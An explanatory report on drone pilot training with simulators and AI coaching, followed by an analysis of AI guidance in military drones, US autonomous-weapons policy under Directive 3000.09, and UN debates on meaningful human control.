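The missing study could be small. Researchers could train one group of pilots with staged takeovers and another with the same number of ordinary flights, then give both groups an unannounced failure six months later. If 90 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second handled it correctly, about 62 pilots per group would be enough for a good chance of detecting the difference. The main difficulty would be choosing failures similar to those pilots will meet at work, because a group that had rehearsed the test itself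 would look better trained than it was.

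## Simulators, automated coaching and practice with AI assistance

Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that an instructor couldn't safely stage with real drones, such as jammed satellite positioning over a town or the loss of radio links to twenty delivery drones at once. Software can score each attempt and adjust how much help the pilot gets on the next one. It is harder to tell whether pilots keep the skill once the help stops, or can use it when flying a real drone.

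### What a drone simulator must reproduce

A simulator repeatedly reads the pilot's controls, calculates the forces on the drone, updates its position and draws the next picture. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a racing simulator that calculates the physics 250 times a second but takes a new command only 50 times a second, so each command lasts for five physics steps. In each step, a simulated controller turns the command into motor thrusts, and the simulator adds air drag.

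These calculations have to match the drone the trainee will fly. The company behind Uncrashed, a simulator for drones flown through an onboard camera, told Commercial UAV News that it models every part of the drone, including the motors, propellers and battery. The battery matters because a drone low on charge may climb slowly, and a pilot who has never seen this may start climbing too late to clear a tree.

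Changing the wind is an easy way to vary the difficulty of a simulated flight. *Efficiency of the Brain Network Is Associated with the Mental Workload* describes a simulator with four settings: no wind, a steady breeze, a strong steady wind and a strong wind from random directions. When the direction is random, the pilot can't just tilt the drone into the wind and hold that angle.

Video delay is easy to overlook. At 10 metres per second, a delay of 150 milliseconds puts the drone 1.5 metres ahead of what the screen shows, and a pilot who trained without any delay will tend to turn late. The picture may also break up at long range. Janes describes a military trainer in which the video gets worse as the simulated drone flies further from its pilot.

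To train pilots for lost links and software faults, a simulator has to reproduce how the autopilot responds as well as how the drone moves. Developers can do this by running the real autopilot software on simulated sensor readings. If they program the simulator from the manual instead, it will reproduce any mistakes in the manual. The Orca that crashed in Warwickshire responded to a disarm signal that, according to its manual, it should have ignored. Pilots trained on a simulator based on that manual would have learned that the disarm switch was harmless.

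A learned component's mistakes are even harder to simulate because they depend on fine details of real images. A detector might find every wire in a simulated landscape but miss one against a real grey sky. An instructor can script a missed wire, but trainees then practise responding to the instructor's guess about how the detector will fail.

### Training for unexpected events

*Assessing Human Factors for Drone Operations in a Simulation Environment* criticises existing simulator courses for concentrating on set patterns, takeoffs and landings, and for giving trainees little feedback on how well they flew. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Simulation-Based Drone Failsafes Training Launched* (2024) describes a course that goes further, for users of ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for multicopters. Trainees start with single failures and move on to complicated ones that require quick decisions,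 and software grades their responses.

The simulator company SIM Factor and Poland's Air Force Institute of Technology (ITWL) are building a system to train drone operators to handle unexpected events. Halldale's *Training Drone Operators to Handle the Unexpected* reports that the instructor will choose the terrain and weather, then introduce such an event during the exercise to see how the trainee responds. The partners intend the system for fire and rescue services, border guards, police, armed forces and businesses. The EU is contributing 6.28 million of the 11.38 million zloty budget. The project started in October 2026 and runs until March 2029, so it is too early to judge how well the training works.

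Instructors will have to keep varying the events, because trainees talk to each other. Choosing events to suit each trainee takes time, which is one reason to automate some of the coaching.

### How an automated coach works

Yuh and Jain (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, had 40 people learn to land a simulated drone with a throttle and joystick. Their software recorded the drone's position, speed and tilt along with the pilot's commands, then gave each attempt a score out of 1,000:

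score = 10 × (position + speed + tilt + similarity) / 4

Each part is worth up to about 100 points. Similarity measures how closely the flight resembles those of proficient pilots. A landing with 100 for position, 88 for speed, 90 for tilt and 60 for similarity scores 845. A safe but clumsy landing gets about 750. The simulator counts a touchdown at up to 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, as safe. Few real drones would survive a landing that fast, so a high score doesn't mean someone could land a real drone.

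The software estimates the trainee's skill by comparing the recorded flight with typical flights from four stages of learning. A novice struggles to keep the drone stable, while a proficient pilot lands it efficiently every time. Trainees also rate their confidence and workload from 0 to 100 after each attempt.

The software then decides whether to help with the controls on the next landing and whether the written feedback should be negative, neutral or positive. For an overconfident beginner, its rules favour negative feedback and no help, so that the trainee sees how they do alone. The software doesn't choose the exercise. The drone's starting position changes in random order every ten landings, though a fuller system could choose it.

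After each block of ten landings, the software also reconsiders its priorities. With the score rescaled to 100, it calculates how far the trainee is from three goals:

- confidence gap = (confidence − score)²
- workload gap = (workload − (100 − score))²
- performance gap = (shortfall below 85)² + a penalty for inconsistent scores

Suppose a trainee averages 80 but reports a confidence of 45 and a workload of 40. The squared gaps are 35² = 1,225 for confidence, 20² = 400 for workload, and 5² = 25 plus the penalty for performance. Unless the penalty is very large, the software will focus on confidence. The workload formula is questionable because it treats a pilot who scores 90 as miscalibrated unless the work feels almost effortless. Some people fly well because they are working hard, and a supervisor with too little to do may stop paying attention.

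In the last five landings, which everyone flew without help, the eight people whose coaching had consistently emphasised workload averaged 934, compared with 652 for the seven whose coaching had emphasised progress. The software set its priorities from each person's results, so strong pilots would tend to end up in the first group and struggling ones in the second, whatever the coaching did. The gap therefore doesn't show that workload coaching works better. Improvement from the first landings to the last didn't differ significantly between the groups. Yuh and Jain also had no group with an unchanging coach, so the experiment can't show whether personalising the coaching helped.

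### Adaptive difficulty

Software can also adjust the task. Suppose a difficulty setting from 0 to 1 controls the strength of the wind. If the software adds 0.05 after each success and subtracts 0.15 after each failure, the difficulty will settle around the level where the trainee succeeds three times out of four, because three increases cancel one decrease.

*Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) compared two programs for teaching 30 university students the rules that ships follow to avoid collisions. One kept the difficulty fixed and gave feedback after a quiz, while the other adjusted the difficulty continuously and gave feedback after every scenario. Students learned more with the second program and found it more engaging, but either the adaptive difficulty or the immediate feedback could have been responsible. The researchers plan to test them separately, which would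 help training companies because immediate feedback may be much easier to add.

Other systems respond to signs of mental effort. *Cognitive Load Aware Virtual Reality Training Platform for Safe Drone Operations* describes one that sets the pace of training from heart rate and skin conductance. In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025), 15 military student pilots tried one version that adjusted the difficulty using their brain signals and another that followed a fixed order. None of them noticed the personalisation, but ten preferred the adaptive version once the experimenter had explained the difference. If the pilots had chosen at random, ten or more would have picked the adaptive version about 15 percent of the time, and a preference doesn't show that they learned more.

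Simulator scores can overstate trainees' piloting skill. In *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft*, trainees averaged 253 seconds to complete a task on the first day and 136 seconds on the fourth. Experienced pilots averaged 179 seconds on their first day. The trainees are unlikely to have become better pilots than the experienced group in four days, so much of their improvement probably came from getting used to the simulator.

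### Practising with help and flying without it

The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and other researchers developed in studies of motor learning, predicts that frequent guidance will improve performance during practice but make learners dependent on it, because they pay too little attention to the cues they will need when it stops. Learners who receive less frequent guidance should therefore perform worse during practice but better afterwards.

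The evidence is mixed on the hypothesis that people remember a skill better if they get feedback only some of the time while learning it. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* tested this by teaching people an unfamiliar arm movement with sound as feedback. Those who heard the sound all the time remembered the movement better afterwards than those who heard it half the time.

Physical guidance may be riskier. *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative* cites experiments in which people learned less well when a device guided their movements. Their bodies adapted to the guiding force, and the adaptation interfered once the force was gone. A drone pilot might similarly learn to push the stick too gently because the software always supplied the rest of the force. But *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reports that joystick guidance helped children learn to steer, and suggests that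 it may be especially good at teaching people when to act.

Many studies of shared control, in which software and pilot both steer, measure only how well people fly with assistance. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), people flying a simulated drone succeeded more often and crashed less with a software copilot. This is a good reason to use a copilot, but it doesn't show that people learn from flying with one.

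People can get worse at assisted flying with practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* found that people flew faster and took more risks as they came to trust the assistant, and some called themselves "reckless". Their average landing error grew from 8 to 11 centimetres. The extra 3 centimetres would rarely matter, but four of the five failed assisted landings came among the final four attempts. Without the assistant, people improved with practice.

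To find out what people have learned from assisted practice, researchers have to test them with the assistance off. *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019) did so and found that the benefit of assisted practice carried over. However, the comparison group hadn't practised at all, so an equal amount of unassisted practice might have worked just as well.

Wang and colleagues compared three AI coaches for drone racing. They trained their own by reinforcement learning on simulated learners, rewarding it for raising a learner's skill rather than for fast assisted laps. In that simulation, beginners benefit most from success, while better pilots learn more from their mistakes. The coach estimated a person's skill at each gate from how quickly they reached it, and generally helped less as they improved. Of the other two coaches, one reduced its help on a fixed schedule,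 and the other changed the pilot's commands as little as it could while keeping the drone safe and on course.

The 33 participants, mostly beginners, flew two laps alone, then 15 coached laps in about 40 minutes, then two more alone. The table compares the two sets of solo laps.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | 27.9% | 3.5 |
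| Help reduced on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Smallest possible corrections | 6.2% | 1.1 |

Only the first coach produced a statistically significant improvement on both measures. But the differences between the coaches were not significant with 11 people per group, so its advantage is promising but unproven. Participants only steered, while software controlled thrust and pitch. No group practised without a coach, so the experiment can't show whether the best coach was better than none.

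Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, included that missing group, though in car simulators. Their assistant steers learners toward situations where they have the most to gain, which it estimates as follows:

learning value = expected result with help − expected result alone

Suppose a drone pilot lands in an open field 98 percent of the time with help and 95 percent alone, a difference of 3 points. On a narrow pad beside a wall, the figures are 90 and 40 percent, a difference of 50 points. On a moving boat in a gale, they are 10 and 5 percent, a difference of 5 points. The assistant would favour the pad beside the wall, because the field is already easy and the boat is too hard even with help.

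Thirty people practised racing and another thirty practised parallel parking. In racing, people who had used this assistant improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as people who had used ordinary blended control. People who had practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice and didn't learn to drive as smoothly. In parking, the assistant's advantage was clearest when people started from an unfamiliar angle. The racers practised for only two laps and the parkers for four attempts, and both groups took their tests soon afterwards, so the results provide little evidence about dependence that develops over months.

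For someone learning on a real drone, fewer crashes would be a strong reason to accept slower progress. In a simulator a crash costs nothing, so the case for practising alone is much better there. (Neither experiment tested the skills of a fleet supervisor, who may never steer at all.)

### From the simulator to real flight

The transfer effectiveness ratio measures how much flying time a simulator saves:

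transfer effectiveness ratio = (flight hours without simulator − flight hours with simulator) / simulator hours

Suppose beginners normally need 20 hours of flying to reach a certain standard, and similar beginners need 14 after 10 hours in a simulator. The ratio is (20 − 14) / 10 = 0.6, so each simulator hour replaces 0.6 hours of flying. Another 10 hours in the simulator might reduce the flying only from 14 hours to 12. The overall ratio would then be 8 / 20 = 0.4, and the extra simulator hours would have saved 0.2 hours of flying each. The ratio is negative if people pick up bad habits in the simulator and then need more than 20 hours of flying to reach the standard.

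At a ratio of 0.6, a simulator saves money only if an hour in it costs less than 60 percent of an hour's flying. Airliner simulators easily meet this condition, but Commercial UAV News notes that small drones are cheap enough to tempt schools to teach the basics on real ones. The ratio isn't much use for dangerous failures, because nobody would practise them over a street, so there are no flight hours to save.

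Even when researchers test whether simulator training transfers, they don't always use a real aircraft. In *Enhancing Pilot ‘Mission’ Projection Through a Virtual Reality Flight Simulator* (2026), people who had practised in a virtual-reality headset kept a simulated Cessna within the permitted limits for 51.7 percent of the flight, compared with 33.3 percent for people who hadn't. Both groups took the test on a desktop simulator.

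Simulator practice has had mixed results when pilots were tested in real aircraft. In Australia, 42 students who had practised on a desktop simulator finished a set of manoeuvres with a real drone an average of 1.00 metre from the starting point, compared with 1.48 metres for 39 students who hadn't. The simulator group had extra practice, so this doesn't show how much real flying the simulator could replace. In crewed aircraft, novice pilots who rehearsed aerobatics on a PC before each lesson flew no better than those who didn't, according to flight recordings.

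Companies that sell drone simulators often make claims that don't show how much their products help pilots learn. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Next Gen Tactical sUAS Flight Simulator Launched* (2025) says PDW SIM, from the drone maker Performance Drone Works, leaves pilots "fully equipped for the most demanding missions", which is a promise rather than a measured result. The maker of Uncrashed cites more than 500,000 pilots and 10 million hours of simulated flight, or about 20 hours each, but these figures don't show how many hours of real flying the simulator saved. Lobaki's *EXPERIMENT* (2025) describes one beginner who trained in virtual reality and then flew a real drone in wind, with results the company calls "nothing short of remarkable". Without a second beginner who skipped the training, there is no way to tell how much it helped. Buyers could ask how many flight hours similar beginners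 needed with and without each product.

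## Military drones: AI guidance, pilot training and decisions about force

Many military drone pilots also start on simulators, but they go on to fly against an enemy who jams radio and satellite signals and tries to shoot the drone down. Software that can keep working without these signals is therefore more useful to them than to someone surveying a roof. If the drone is armed, how control is divided between pilot and software also affects who decides to use force.

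### What AI does for the pilot

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the onboard camera's view and steers by hand, usually without the position hold that makes a camera drone easy to fly. If the radio link fails, the pilot can no longer see through the camera or steer the drone. This often happens near the end of a flight, because hills, trees and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

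AI can help with navigation earlier in the flight. When jamming blocks satellite positioning, software can use visual-inertial odometry, as civil drones do, or match camera images of the ground to a stored map. In fog, or over fresh snow or open water, the camera picks up few features that either method can use.

A trained network can also mark possible vehicles or people in the picture, so that a tired pilot is less likely to miss them. How far the pilot can rely on the marks depends on how common military vehicles are where the drone is flying. Suppose a network marks 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2 percent of civilian ones. On roads with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it will mark about 10 military and 20 civilian vehicles, so about two thirds of its marks will be wrong. With 500 of each, about 2 percent will be wrong.

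In the last part of a flight, software can keep the drone heading toward a target the pilot has chosen, even if the link to the pilot fails. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes how people piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, and gave up control only for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their own flight paths if they lost the signal.

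### Claimed gains in success rates

Bondar (2025), an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. This is the best-known figure for the benefit, but such wide, round ranges look like estimates by people in the field rather than counts of flights. Those people also have an interest in a high figure, since drone makers want orders and Ukraine's government wants foreign money for its drone industry.

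The starting hit rate is also uncertain. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, counted the unit's missions and published the results in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. The drone hit its intended target on 43 percent of flights. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 percent when Jajcay included missions that the crew had turned down because of weather, faults or interference. Jajcay had no product to sell, but the count covers only one unit over a few months.

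If AI guidance raised that unit's success rate to 75 percent, someone could accurately say that the rate had tripled (from 25 percent) or that it had less than doubled (from 43 percent). A manufacturer would presumably choose the first description.

Final guidance by itself can also raise the success rate only to a limited extent. If 60 percent of drones reach the target area, pilots guide half of those to the target, and everything else works 80 percent of the time, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 percent. Perfect final guidance would raise it only to 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 = 48 percent. A jump to 75 percent would also require better navigation or more reliable drones, unless the crews with AI guidance were flying easier missions. Comparing the same crews on similar missions with the guidance on and off would largely show how much of the improvement came from the guidance.

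### Training in Ukraine and the US Army

According to Jajcay, the basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks, but becoming highly proficient takes months. Jajcay doubted the quality of the graduates, and most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped the course and learned on the job.

The US Army first ran its Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, in August 2025. It lasted three weeks, and students practised in simulators before flying real drones. Ukrainian pilots fly against real jamming nearly every day after finishing their own course, which gives them practice the US Army can't match.

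Course length is a poor measure of training effort unless the dropout rate comes with it. The time spent per qualified pilot is

training weeks per qualified pilot = course length / share of students who pass

If, for example, 80 percent passed a five-week course and 50 percent passed a three-week one, the results would be 6.25 and 6 weeks, or nearly the same. A short course can look efficient mainly because it fails people whom a longer one would have taught. (This assumes that students who fail stay to the end.)

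AI guidance should make some pilot training unnecessary. Keeping a fast drone on a small, moving object while the video breaks up is one of the hardest skills an FPV pilot learns, and students can spend less time on it if software does it for them. In the civilian landing experiment, beginners with a learned assistant did as well as experienced pilots, which supports this idea. But that assistant worked almost every time, and nobody was trying to defeat it.

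The pilot still has to plan the route, judge the weather and the signal, and find and recognise the target. Jajcay's experience that proficiency takes months is evidence that these skills matter, but it comes mostly from hand-flown drones, so it can't show how much a good assistant would help. The guidance also adds to the course, because students have to learn to tell which object the software is following, what it tends to confuse, and when to cancel. If they may have to fly without the guidance, they need manual skills too, and the course gets longer.

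US policy requires some of this extra training. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained to use such a weapon with appropriate judgment and within the law of war. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The directive doesn't specify a number of training hours or a test.

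### Combat video as training data

The war in Ukraine has produced more drone video than any earlier war, and developers want to use it to train recognition networks. Reuters reported in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024) that one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had gathered 2 million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews. Hale reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026) that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours to train AI for drones.

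Combat video shows mud, smoke, camouflage and bad reception, which are hard to reproduce on a test range. But the number of hours of video is a poor measure of how much a network can learn from it, because most of the video shows empty fields, and thousands of consecutive frames may show the same truck from the same angle.

Someone also has to label the footage. Watching 500,000 hours once at normal speed would take 250 people a year. Software can select the interesting parts first, but it will tend to choose footage of the kinds of object it already recognises and skip the kinds it doesn't.

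The labels can contain errors that nobody can now correct. An attack drone's video ends at impact, so it doesn't show what the drone hit or who was inside. If the crew mistook a farmer's van for a military one and the labeller accepted their word, the network is trained to classify such vans as military. Crews also point their cameras at what they expect to attack, so the video shows little ordinary civilian life, and the network's training includes few of the cases where a mistake would be worst.

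The video also becomes outdated quickly. Armies change their vehicles, camouflage and habits, partly because drones target them. A network trained on summer video from eastern Ukraine may do badly there in winter, and worse in another country, where civilians drive different cars. To find these failures before the network is used in combat, developers would need to test it on video from places and seasons absent from the training data.

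### One engagement, from search to strike

Suppose a scout sees an armoured vehicle near a village, and a commander sends an armed drone to find it. The commander decides what the drone may attack, in what area and for how long. The drone flies there and its software marks three vehicles. The pilot compares them with the scout's description, rejects two, looks for civilians near the third and asks for approval. Once the commander confirms, the drone starts its approach. The pilot keeps watching and can call off the attack if a bus pulls up, but only while the link to the drone works.

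Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons mainly by who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the target or specific group of targets that a person has chosen. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop.

| Stage | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, without supervision |
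|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task, area and time | Person decides | Person decides | Person decides |
| Searching and marking objects | Software may do it | Software does it | Software does it |
| Choosing the target | Person decides | Software decides | Software decides |
| Starting the attack | Person confirms | Software goes ahead unless the person objects | Software goes ahead |
| Final approach | Person can cancel if the design and link allow it | Person can cancel | Nobody needs to be able to cancel |

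A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't have to let anyone cancel an attack after launch. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target before launch. A drone that loses its link and completes the attack by itself can belong in the same category. If the link fails twenty seconds before impact, the decision to strike rests on what the pilot had seen by then. People may therefore have less control over the end of an attack with a semi-autonomous weapon than with an autonomous one, even though they have more choice at the start.

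Target groups raise the same problem over a longer time. In an example from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance finds a particular formation of tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one at a time, or whether the commander would be responsible if the drones attacked something else. The directive says that a type of tank is too broad to be a specific target group, but it doesn't specify how far a group can spread out and still count as one.

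A drone's hardware often doesn't show which category it is in. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. A UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link, and some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian drone, the V2U, can search for, choose and attack targets without human involvement. Ukraine had the wreckage to examine, but it also benefits from making Russian weapons sound frightening.

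Confirmation can also become a formality when targets arrive quickly. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on a Washington hearing about this in September. The worry comes largely from the war in Iran, where Palantir's Maven targeting system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams sharing the work equally would each have had about 29 minutes per target, so the total doesn't show how carefully anyone checked.

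One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If a supplier can't tell what its software contributed, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell whether the people approving targets could have caught the mistake.

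### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and where it operates.

Other, more specific provisions require the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The services must test the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after software changes.

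Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, so a drone that only guides itself to a target its pilot has chosen needs testing and a legal review but not the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

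US policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) pointed out that the original directive did neither, and the same is true of the 2023 version. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called the new text the first major update since 2012. Experts told Breaking Defense that it mostly clarified the process and added no major new limits. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for attack, but the Pentagon has not said so directly.

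Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also wants the Pentagon to limit the waivers and make its reviews transparent. Transparency matters because outsiders can't judge a standard as loose as "appropriate" without seeing how officials apply it.

The provisions described above are from the 2023 version of the directive, which may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directed the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster use of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct.

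Congress may write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase in its draft defence bill for 2027. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but it would need Congress to change a law.

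### The UN talks and "meaningful human control"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The latest UN arms conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The members instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

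The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down. The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, which is some progress, but the same states can block a binding version in 2028.

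Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons say that most governments support one. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counts 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026). JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, and a state that is open to negotiating might still reject the text.

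Many of them want the treaty to require "meaningful human control", the phrase the ICRC uses. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, Britain's policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and refers to meaningful control through human involvement that suits the context, while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility. Good decisions before launch could satisfy the American phrase, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still affect what happens afterwards.

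Phrases such as "in the loop" do not specify how much time or information a person needs. A pilot with one blurred picture and three seconds to decide still counts as being in the loop. Even with more time, people tend to accept what software recommends. A more useful definition would require that the person could see enough to recognise a mistake, had time to do so, and was able to stop the attack.

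### A ban, new rules or existing law

The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that choose people as targets. The law of war protects civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters, and software has to recognize these people by how they look and move. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that this takes judgment that more data won't supply. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

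Ramos describes authorising an attack in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The attack struck the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The mistake complicates the case for human judgment, and Ramos accepts that AI which flagged contradictions might have helped. But Ramos knew at once who was responsible and told the commander so. With an autonomous weapon, it may be hard to find anyone who made the decision. A network installed in a thousand drones can also repeat the same mistake across all of them before anybody notices.

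The main difficulty with a ban is enforcement. If a software setting determines whether a drone waits for a person's approval, inspectors can't tell from the outside whether it will wait in a war. A ban could still influence what armies buy, how they train and what they are willing to admit to, but a government that expected its enemy to cheat would be tempted to keep the option of operating without approval.

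Regulation would allow some autonomous weapons and restrict others according to the risk. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, which are much easier to identify than a fighter in a crowd. A treaty could prohibit the worst cases and limit the others by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that combines prohibitions and regulations in this way. The US government opposes a treaty, but its directive already reflects part of this idea by treating supervised defence against equipment more leniently than other autonomous attacks.

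Rules that require human approval work only if someone checks how they are applied. Suppose people approve 999 of every 1,000 targets that software proposes, and a later review finds that 50 of the 1,000 were wrong. They would have formally met the requirement but caught at most one of the 50 errors. Armies could record how long each person had to decide, what they saw and how often they refused. But armies would be reluctant to show those records to anyone else, so a treaty would probably have to leave the review to each country.

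Those who favor relying on existing law point out that it already applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions. Russia argues that these rules are enough, while the United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. A treaty that the main military powers refused to join would bind mostly states that don't have these weapons. If software someday makes fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, at least for some tasks, a ban would lead to more deaths.

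Russia and the United States also have the most to gain from keeping their freedom to develop such weapons, and states without them give up little by supporting a ban, but these interests don't decide which side is right. The more serious problem is that existing law relies on a person being able to learn that circumstances have changed. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but nobody can learn this once a drone is out of contact. Criminal responsibility generally depends on what a person intended or knew, so if the drone then mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier in a way that neither its commander nor its developers foresaw, a court may be unable to convict anyone.
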